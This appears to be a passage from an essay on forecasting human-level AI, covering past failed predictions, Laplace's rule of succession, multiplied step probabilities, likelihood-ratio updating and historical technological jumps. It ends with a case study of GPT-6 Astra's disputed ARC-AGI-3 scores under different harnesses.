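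Survey respondents also predict later dates than people who make public statements. AI Impacts compared similar groups and found a difference of roughly a decade, presumably because people with exciting opinions are more willing to publish them. Published predictions therefore mostly reflect the views of a field's optimists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) acknowledges that surveys have a different weakness, which is that respondents are experts in AI research but may have no particular skill at forecasting.

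### Were the early AI researchers as wrong as people say?

Critics often begin the list of failures with the founders of AI, who supposedly promised thinking machines within a few years. In a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the famous predictions to their original sources. He concluded that AI hype probably peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate it in retelling.

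His clearest example is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot named Shakey hurrying from office to office, although its builders said they had never demonstrated it to the reporter.

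Herbert Simon, another founder, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon then listed jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage, including some manual work and much face-to-face service. This softens the prediction less than it might seem, because people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines do better, as long as the machines are more useful elsewhere. Simon was probably forecasting how jobs would be divided, but his claim about what machines could do was still wrong.

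Other early predictions were as bold as their reputation suggests. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1962, Good guessed 1978, but by 1970 he had pushed his guess back 16 years, to 1994, give or take ten years.

Most researchers were more cautious than the few who made the famous predictions, or at least quieter. The earliest known survey, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The last group, the largest, has not been wrong yet. Counting only the famous quotations gives a failure rate of nearly 100%, but that rate describes a few confident people rather than the field.

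Muehlhauser also thinks the boom of the early 1980s had little to do with human-level AI. Companies were excited about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring a computer order. The collection he used has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two of them by Moravec, and all three were based on comparing computers with the brain. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn their colleagues what would happen if expectations rose too high.

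### Forecasts from people who knew one another

Muehlhauser looked at the same 65 forecasts that AI Impacts had cleaned up, and found that 46 of them, about 70%, came from three groups:

- Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- Eighteen came from what he called a "relatively tight-knit" group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, many of them on the extropian list or SL4.
- Twenty-three came from people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

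The search for predictions was not neutral either. Yudkowsky's institute commissioned it, and he was one of the futurists himself. Muehlhauser suspected that people with other contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts.

The eighteen futurists matter most here because critics treat their failures as a long losing streak. Those failures are weaker evidence than eighteen wrong forecasts from strangers using different methods would be, because the members of the extropian list read the same books, used Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and discussed one another's dates. If they all assumed that software would arrive soon after the hardware, that one mistake would make all their forecasts wrong.

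Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If *n* forecasts have errors with an average correlation of *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasts. Nobody has measured *r* for the extropians, but even a moderate value makes a great difference. If *r* is 0.2, eighteen forecasts are worth about four independent ones. If it is 0.5, they are worth about two. Adding more members of the same list hardly helps, because at 0.5 even a thousand forecasts could not be worth more than two.

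### The hype cycle

Many people assume that enthusiasm for a technology follows a standard pattern, which the research firm Gartner has drawn as a "hype cycle" since 1995. After a breakthrough, expectations rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", then collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" when the first products disappoint. People gradually learn what the technology is good for, and it reaches a "plateau of productivity". Every year Gartner places new technologies along the curve and estimates how long each will take to reach the plateau.

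The curve may describe some technologies well, but AI does not fit a single cycle. It peaked in the 1960s and again, with expert systems, in the 1980s, before the present boom. Molecular nanotechnology peaked around 2000 and has never reached a plateau.

Since the curve always ends in success, it can mislead an enthusiast into thinking that recovery must follow disappointment. A sceptic can also misread it, by taking very high expectations as a sign that the technology is about to fail. High expectations are evidence about investors and journalists, but much weaker evidence about how hard the remaining technical problems are.

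### Does a failed forecast count against the next one?

Defenders of AI forecasting rightly reply to the list of failures that any forecast that comes due before human-level AI arrives must fail. Everyone who predicted that a powered aeroplane would fly before 1902 was wrong, but those failures did not make the Wright brothers' flight in 1903 any less likely.

Past failures are also an unrepresentative sample of forecasts, because short forecasts come due first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year forecasts had failed, along with two twenty-year forecasts and one thirty-year forecast. Ten-year forecasts make up half of these failures but only a third of all the forecasts. A list of failures therefore makes forecasters seem to have expected AI sooner than they did.

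Armstrong and Sotala compared the 15 failed predictions in their data with all the others. The two sets looked alike, so they inferred that recent forecasters were probably repeating earlier forecasters' mistakes. AI Impacts used a similar example to show that this inference does not work. If forecasting habits had stayed the same, the failed predictions should have had shorter time horizons than the rest.

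Critics can also count the same fact too many times. If fifteen people predicted that AI would arrive in various years before 2012, their failures together show only that it had not arrived by 2012, which we already know. Beyond that, each failure is evidence only about the forecaster and their method.

Yudkowsky's 2021 calculation failed because he assumed that hardware was sufficient, and people who make the same assumption today should be trusted less as a result. AI Impacts compared forecasts made before and after 2000 and found that both groups put AI a similar number of years away. It concluded that if the older methods were bad, this similarity is "some mark against current methods". However, similar timelines do not prove similar reasoning, and most of the forecasts in the collection were made within twenty years of one another.

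Present-day forecasters can reply that they now measure what AI systems do instead of comparing chips with brains. This is an improvement, but a forecaster who extends a line of test scores until AI can do all research still assumes that a measurable trend includes everything that matters, as Moravec and Kurzweil did with computer speed.

When a method loses credibility, it makes sense to return to what you would have believed without it. A broken barometer's forecast of rain is no reason to expect sunshine. Past failures can therefore cancel the support that a confident forecaster gives to a date such as 2030, but they can't lower that date's probability below the base rate, which is how often such things have happened before.

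### Which past cases are relevant?

To find a base rate, a forecaster first has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about the future of AI often disagree less about the technology than about the history of technological change. They give the example of the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

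Adams knew nothing of computers, so he doesn't belong on a list of failed AI forecasts. But he belongs on a list of people who extended an exponential curve until it broke history in two, and so does Kurzweil. Here are some of the classes that a forecaster might choose:

- **Dated predictions of a Singularity.** None has come true, but most came from a few circles of people.
- **Years of research on AI.** None has produced human-level AI so far.
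- **Ambitious technologies that people seriously tried to build.** Some succeeded, though often after many decades.
- **Revolutions in economic growth, such as farming and industry.** These have happened, but only a few times. Hanson used them to argue that another may be due.
- **Confident claims that AI would not do something soon.** Many of these have failed as well, as the experts' forecasts for the mathematics Olympiad did.

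No rule identifies the right reference class, and people tend to prefer the one that suits them. Armstrong and Sotala suggest a partial test: imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the model would still hold. They thought Moore's law needed little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. Hanson's model did worse because it seemed to require that the industrial revolution could hardly have happened at a very different time.

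Using several reference classes is safer than using one. The choice of class matters less when they give similar answers, and the forecaster can use any disagreement between them to judge how uncertain to be.

### Laplace's rule

When something has never happened, its past frequency is zero, but a probability of zero would mean that it could never happen. In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way round this. He supposed that an event has some fixed chance of happening in each trial, and that before the first trial every value of that chance, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. After *n* trials with *s* successes, the probability of success in the next trial is then

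(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Laplace applied his rule of succession to the sunrise. According to Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, he assumed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that it would rise the next day.

For AI, let each year be a trial, starting with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where the field got its name. That makes 70 trials by 2026 and no successes, if no existing system counts as human-level. The chance for the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. For the next ten years, the chance of failing every time is

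71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × … × 80/81 = 71/81,

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. The chance of at least one success is therefore 10/81, or about 12%. It reaches 50% only after another 71 years, in 2097.

Under the rule, each year without AI reduces the chance of AI arriving the next year, but the drop soon becomes very small. One more year without success lowers the chance from 1/72 to 1/73, which gives little reason to abandon a forecast.

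The rule's weakness is its early predictions. In 1956 it would have given human-level AI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is more optimistic than even Minsky was. Tom Davidson, who studied the rule for Open Philanthropy, identified "severe problems" of this kind. In a discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he noted that the early predictions also depend on how long a trial lasts. With one-day trials, the rule gives 50% for the first day and over 99% for the first year, but with thirty-year trials it gives 50% for the first thirty years.

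The length chosen for each trial matters much less after a long run of failures. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a formula that doesn't depend on that length. After *n* years without a success, the formula gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m*) for the next *m* years. For AI, with *n* at 70 years, that is 10/80, or 12.5%, for the next decade.

Davidson's solution was to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. He looked at some of the best examples of fast technological progress and found that reaching a milestone had taken more than 50 years on average, even though his list left out the failures. If someone in 1956 had therefore started at 2% for the first year, then after 70 years of failure the chance would be 1/120, or 0.8%, for the next year and 10/129, or about 8%, for the next ten.

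### Counting computing power instead of years

Calendar years are an odd unit for measuring AI research, because a few dozen people worked on it in 1956 and a large industry does now. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* raises the objection that trials in different years are not alike, because technology keeps improving, which should make success more likely. One way to allow for this is to measure trials by growth in computing power instead of by year.

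The computing used to train the largest AI systems has grown by a factor of roughly 10²¹ since the late 1950s, or about 70 doublings in about 70 years. But in recent years the doublings have come about every six months. Counting each doubling as a trial, the next year would bring two trials instead of one, and the next ten years would bring twenty. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 2/73, or 2.7%, for the next year and 20/91, or 22%, for the next ten.

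Ten more years at that rate would require a million times as much computing, which companies may be unable to afford. If growth slowed to one doubling every two years, the next decade would include only five trials, and the chance would be 5/76, or under 7%. The forecaster now has to predict spending and chip supply, which is somewhat easier than predicting AI progress directly.

One could also count each fixed amount of computing as a trial, so that a system with a thousand times as much computing gets a thousand times as many chances. If the total amount ever used quadruples every year, next year will bring three times as many trials as all of history so far, and the rule gives a 75% chance of human-level AI within twelve months.

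| What counts as a trial | Next year | Next ten years | Chance it gave in advance of no human-level AI by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1.4% | 12% | 1.4% |
| A year, starting from 2% | 0.8% | 8% | 41% |
| A doubling of computing power | 2.7% | 22% | 1.4% |
| A fixed amount of computing | 75% | Almost 100% | Practically zero |

The last column counts past failures against a method. Treating each fixed amount of computing as a trial would also have given a 75% chance last year and the year before. If the quadrupling had gone on for ten years, the chance of ten misses in a row would be about one in a million, so this method is almost certainly wrong. Starting from 2% does best, but Davidson chose his method after seeing most of the record.

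None of these calculations depends on what AI systems can do, so they would all give the same result whether the systems of 2026 could prove theorems or could barely play draughts.

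## How much should one new advance change a forecast?

Most new advances should move a forecast by a few percentage points at most. An advance is strong evidence that a transformation is near only if it would probably not have happened while the transformation was still far away. Most advances would have happened either way. A few results meet that standard, and ignoring them is as much a mistake as overreacting to routine improvements such as faster chips.

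### The first-step fallacy

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) described a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in every branch of early AI research. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos played legal but poor chess on a reduced board. A year later Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 the chess program Simon had helped write lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

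Machine translation was a more expensive example. By 1954 a computer could look up words one at a time in a stored dictionary, and many researchers thought a working translator would come soon. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, explained that they were wrong because the many problems they had solved quickly were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard. American government agencies spent about $16 million on the research over the next ten years.

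Bar-Hillel called this mistake the first-step fallacy. Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes Dreyfus, who defined it as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, so even a trivial improvement to a program counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this reasoning to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

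A monkey that climbs a tree gets closer to the moon, but we can't use its height to estimate how long the rest of the journey will take, because climbing can't get it past the top of the tree. Similarly, a first technical success measures progress toward a singularity only if the same method will cover the remaining distance.

Dreyfus was too pessimistic. He classed the translation of natural language as "totally intractable" for digital computers, and thought AI was already close to its limits. Computers now translate between hundreds of languages. He allowed that machines of an entirely different sort might succeed, but neural networks, though they work very differently from the programs he was criticising, still run on digital computers. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) called his critique "very prescient", which is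 fair as a judgement on the methods of the 1960s.

Mitchell, a computer scientist, cited the description of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence" as one example of the fallacy. She also listed conversational companions among the technologies that had turned out much harder to build than people expected, but within a few years a great many people were using GPT-3's successors as companions. The inference she criticised was still a bad one in 2021, even if its conclusion proves true, because nobody could tell from GPT-3 how far its methods would go.

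### Listing the steps that remain

A forecaster can avoid the fallacy by writing down what still has to happen. After IBM spelled its name in xenon atoms, for example, the list for an assembler would have included forming strong bonds, carrying out many kinds of reaction, building in three dimensions, reloading the tools, keeping error rates very low and self-copying.

Suppose each of these six steps has a 70% chance of success by some date, provided the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all six succeed is

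0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.12,

or 12%. This surprises many people, because every step on the list will probably succeed.

If researchers complete the first step on the list, the chance that the whole project succeeds rises from 12% to 17%, because five uncertain steps remain. Someone who thinks of the project as "a sixth of the way there" would probably expect a much larger increase. Armstrong and his colleagues point out that uncovering hidden assumptions generally makes a forecast less certain, since a model doesn't cover futures in which one of its assumptions fails.

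### When multiplying misleads

The result depends on how finely the forecaster divides the work. If the forecaster splits each of the six steps in two and gives every half a 70% chance, the total falls from 12% to 1.4%, though the project hasn't changed. To keep the total at 12%, the forecaster would have to give each half a chance of about 84%.

A more serious objection is that steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the whole problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 95% chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 45% chance. Each step still has a 70% chance of success on its own, but the chance that all six succeed is now 37%, because every step is likely to succeed if the problem is easy. An early success is also more informative here, since it suggests that the problem is easy.

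There may also be more than one route. If the first fails, researchers might reach the same goal by another.

| Assumption | Chance at the start | After one step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps at 70% each | 12% | 17% |
| Twelve steps at 70% each | 1.4% | 2% |
| Six steps, all easy or all hard | 37% | 53% |
| Two independent routes of six steps each | 22% | 27% |

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They entered it in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that could do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean less than $25 an hour, and listed ten things that had to go right:

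| Step | Chance, given the steps before |
|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% |
| A way to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% |

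The product is 0.4%. They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and told readers to check especially whether the estimate ignored parallel routes or treated each step as if the others had not happened.

They denied making either, and they have a good answer on the second, because they did adjust the steps to one another. They expected companies in a world on its way to AGI to build chip factories much faster than today. They also expected more regulation and a greater risk of war, since governments and rival powers would be alarmed. Some connections between the steps lower the total, although critics usually assume that allowing for connections will raise it.

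The 16% figure for running costs is weaker. It depends partly on an estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which is at least 5,000 times Kurzweil's figure and a million times Moravec's. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for an error of several orders of magnitude. Even if that step were certain, their overall probability would rise only to 2.5%. A critic would have to disagree with them about several steps to get above 10%.

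Much of the pessimism also comes from the contest's definition of AGI. An AI that did all the world's office and laboratory work but had no good robots to control would not count, even though it could transform society.

The forecast has 17 years to run, so nobody can score it yet. But 0.4% leaves very little room for a mistake in the framework. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the list is badly wrong, and that the true probability would then be 30%, which is within the judges' range. The overall probability would be about 3.4%, more than eight times the forecast.

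### Working out the change in odds

A list of steps gives a starting forecast. To revise it after a piece of news, it is easiest to work in odds. A probability of 5% means 5 chances in favour and 95 against, or odds of 1 to 19. The forecaster multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the news is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

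A forecaster might start with a 5% chance that a transformation is near, which is odds of 1 to 19. A typical milestone might have a 90% chance of happening by now if the transformation is near, and a 60% chance if it is far away. The milestone is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the transformation is near, so seeing it changes the odds to 1.5 to 19 and raises the forecast to about 7%.

A second milestone might have a 50% chance of happening if the transformation is near and a 5% chance if it is far. Even an optimist would expect it less than the first, but the ratio between its two probabilities is 10, so reaching it raises the forecast to 34%. Enthusiasts often argue that a milestone is just what we would see if the Singularity were coming. That argument addresses only the first probability, and the forecast depends just as much on the chance of seeing the milestone if the transformation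 is far.

Enough small milestones can still produce great confidence. Ten milestones with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 58, which raises the forecast from 5% to 75%. This calculation is valid only if the milestones are independent, meaning that if you already knew whether the transformation was near, learning of one milestone would not change how likely you thought the others were. The hardware news that Charles Hixson collected in 2001 did not meet this condition, because all of it came from the same steady improvement in electronics. If nine of the ten milestones were bound to follow from the first, only the first should count, and the forecast should rise only to 7%.

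| News, starting from 5% | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One weak milestone | 1.5 | 7% |
| One strong milestone | 10 | 34% |
| Ten weak milestones, treated as independent | 58 | 75% |
| Ten weak milestones, nine of which follow from the first | 1.5 | 7% |

People also seldom hear about milestones that failed to arrive. The weak milestone had a 10% chance of not arriving if the transformation was near and a 40% chance if it was far away. The ratio for its absence is therefore a quarter, which would lower a forecast of 5% to 1.3%. If the transformation is far away, about six out of ten such milestones should still happen. Someone who starts at 5% and reads only about those six will raise the forecast to 37%, even if all ten milestones are independent, although counting the other four as well would lower it to about 0.2%.

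### How often does technology jump ahead of its trend?

The second probability, for a world in which the transformation is far away, is hard to estimate without knowing how often technology surprises people. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the most thorough attempt to measure this. It measures each jump by how many years ahead of trend it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A machine that now reaches 800 has made 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years ahead of trend.

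According to AI Impacts (2019), the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps in technological progress, many from questions they had posted on Facebook and Quora. They completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends. They counted jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and called them large if they reached a hundred years. They called a jump robust if, in their judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new result plainly broke it.

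| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Jumps of ten years or more | 88 |
| Jumps of a hundred years or more | 39 |
| Large jumps that were also robust | 14 |
| Events that caused those 14 jumps | 10 |
| Trends with at least one large, robust jump | 12 of 38 |

The 12 trends make up 32% of the sample, but this is a rough upper limit because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Even in this sample, only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps.

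*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, which include an Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the first intercontinental missile and a new kind of superconductor. Nuclear weapons made the most extreme jump. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the strength of TNT, weight for weight, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

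Even penicillin, a famous advance, caused no jump in any measure of syphilis that the researchers checked. Neither of the two AI trends showed a jump. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of trend stands out on the chart.

A jump also doesn't have to be followed by further progress. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. The size of British warships had been growing along a curve that seemed to reach infinity in the late 1860s, much like computer speed in Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation. But the *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years, and by many measures no one built a larger ship for about forty years.

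A forecaster can use the study to check claims that a new result is unprecedented, starting from the fact that few results are. The study does not directly estimate how often a jump in one measure changes the rest of society, so it does not show whether a transformation is coming.

### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI claimed that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, with a score of 99.9%. In the test, an AI plays games it has never seen and must work out the rules and the goal of each without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of the games.

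ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model on the same day. They came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test:

| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Only the notes it chooses to write | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

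The standard harness score is better for comparing models because the harness treats every company's model alike. The adapter score better reflects how OpenAI's customers could use the model, and few people would judge a human player's ability by making him forget his reasoning after each move. OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this in July, when the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official harness and 38.3% on OpenAI's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings as fair if they were open to all customers and companies clearly reported both the settings and the cost.

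Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admitted that the site's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, 34 points more than on the standard harness at full effort. Much of the apparent leap from Sol to Astra therefore came from a change in what information the model could retain.

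The remaining improvement was still very large. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had set the previous record on the standard harness, 30.2%, in July. Earlier in the year, two leading models had scored below half a percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. But it is hard to call Astra's result a robust jump in AI Impacts' sense, because the test is only months old and there is no long trend to compare the result with.

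ARC Prize refused to treat the result as proof of AGI, saying that the games were closed and predictable, unlike the real world. Its president, Greg Kamradt, nevertheless called Astra "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance" on OpenAI's launch page. The two statements are compatible, since a model can get much better at learning unfamiliar games and still be unable to do most jobs.

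A test with AGI in its title is easily mistaken for a measure of AGI. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the names. He called such names "wishful mnemonics", and Mitchell applied the phrase to tests that researchers name after the ability they hope to measure.

Astra improved less on tests closer to ordinary work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% at operating a computer, up from 65.7% for Sol, but it was faster, taking about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. On a test of automating multi-step office work, Astra scored 41.4%.

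Suppose someone starts from the base rate of about 12% for human-level AI within ten years and wants to update on Astra. If human-level AI is that close, they might give a 60% chance that some model would saturate a test like this in 2026. If it is not, they might still say 30%, because Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests of AI often saturate within two years of their release. The ratio of the two chances is 2, which raises the forecast from 12% to 21%. Someone who thought the second chance was only 10% would have a ratio of 6 and should go up to 45%. Both are using invented numbers, but they can now see that they disagree about how easily a model could master such games while human-level AI was still far away.

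The difference between a score of 62.7% and one of 99.9% matters much less to this calculation than it did to the headlines. OpenAI also said that Astra had saturated a test of advanced mathematics and one of hacking. If the forecaster gave each of the three results a ratio of 2 and multiplied the ratios, the forecast would reach 52%. But the results are not independent evidence, because one model produced all three.

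### "Welcome to the AGI era"

At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went beyond the test scores and predicted that people would look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about this time, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. He added, "I think it might be about this model," and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Astra's scores on office tasks are well short of that. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, observed that Brockman was making a historical claim, not reporting a measurement. Bauschard compared Astra to the first smartphone, which began an era without all the features of later phones, and settled on "Proto-AGI".

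Brockman was also talking about AGI, not the Singularity. Machines could outperform people at most paid work while change remained fairly gradual and easy to follow, especially if businesses adopted them slowly.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, gave his view the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He accepted that Astra seemed to be a genuine advance. It worked out the games by building compact symbolic models of their rules, and he had argued for years that AI needed something like this. But he thought nobody yet knew how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

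Within weeks OpenAI abandoned its plans to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. This is poor evidence either way about Brockman's claim, since a company might hold back a model because it is unreliable or because it is very capable. The claim can't be proved wrong before about 2028, when people will be able to look back. Even if AGI has arrived by then, they could reasonably date its arrival to any of several models.

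Companies have announced new eras before. IBM called its question-answering system Watson "a first step into cognitive systems, a new era of computing". Such an announcement is weak evidence on its own, because companies have commercial reasons to make one whether or not it is true.

### When should one result change a forecast a lot?

The clearest case for a large change is a result that the forecaster's own theory had ruled out. Someone in 1965 might have been 99% sure that Dreyfus was right and that no digital computer would ever translate ordinary language well. If Dreyfus was right, good machine translation might have one chance in a thousand of appearing within a lifetime. If he was wrong, it might have an even chance. A working translator is therefore 500 times as likely if he was wrong, and seeing one raises the probability that he was wrong from 1% to 83%. The forecaster should then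 abandon the theory, but the translator doesn't show when computers will do everything else.

A single advance can also matter a lot when it completes the last missing step. According to Grace, ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, although aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, because no aeroplane could fly the 1,600 miles without stopping. The first one that could crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. The same small improvement in range a few years earlier would not have broken the record. Someone who had followed the range of aeroplanes as well as their speed could have seen the jump coming.

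Some jumps are followed by faster progress. Grace noticed a sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these it coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. In superconductors, the highest working temperature rose by 0.4 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. If the pattern holds up, a forecaster who sees a robust jump should revise the expected rate of progress instead of assuming that the old trend will resume from a higher point.

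It helps to decide in advance which results would justify a large change. Sarma and his colleagues suggest two for people who believe human-level AI is a long way off. One is an AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and the other is the automation of more than half of AI research. They offer these as examples and do not calculate likelihood ratios for them. Both are much closer to the transformation itself than a game score is, and either would be hard to explain if AI were going to stay a limited tool for decades.

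The first could be tested fairly soon. If METR's 80% time horizon kept doubling every four months from its four hours in early 2026, it would reach two working weeks around mid-2027, though models have so far succeeded much more often on METR's tasks than on real work. Sarma and his colleagues recommend following several imperfect signals, because companies can train their models towards any single test. A forecaster who writes down both probabilities before the next release will find it harder to adjust the second afterwards to suit the result.
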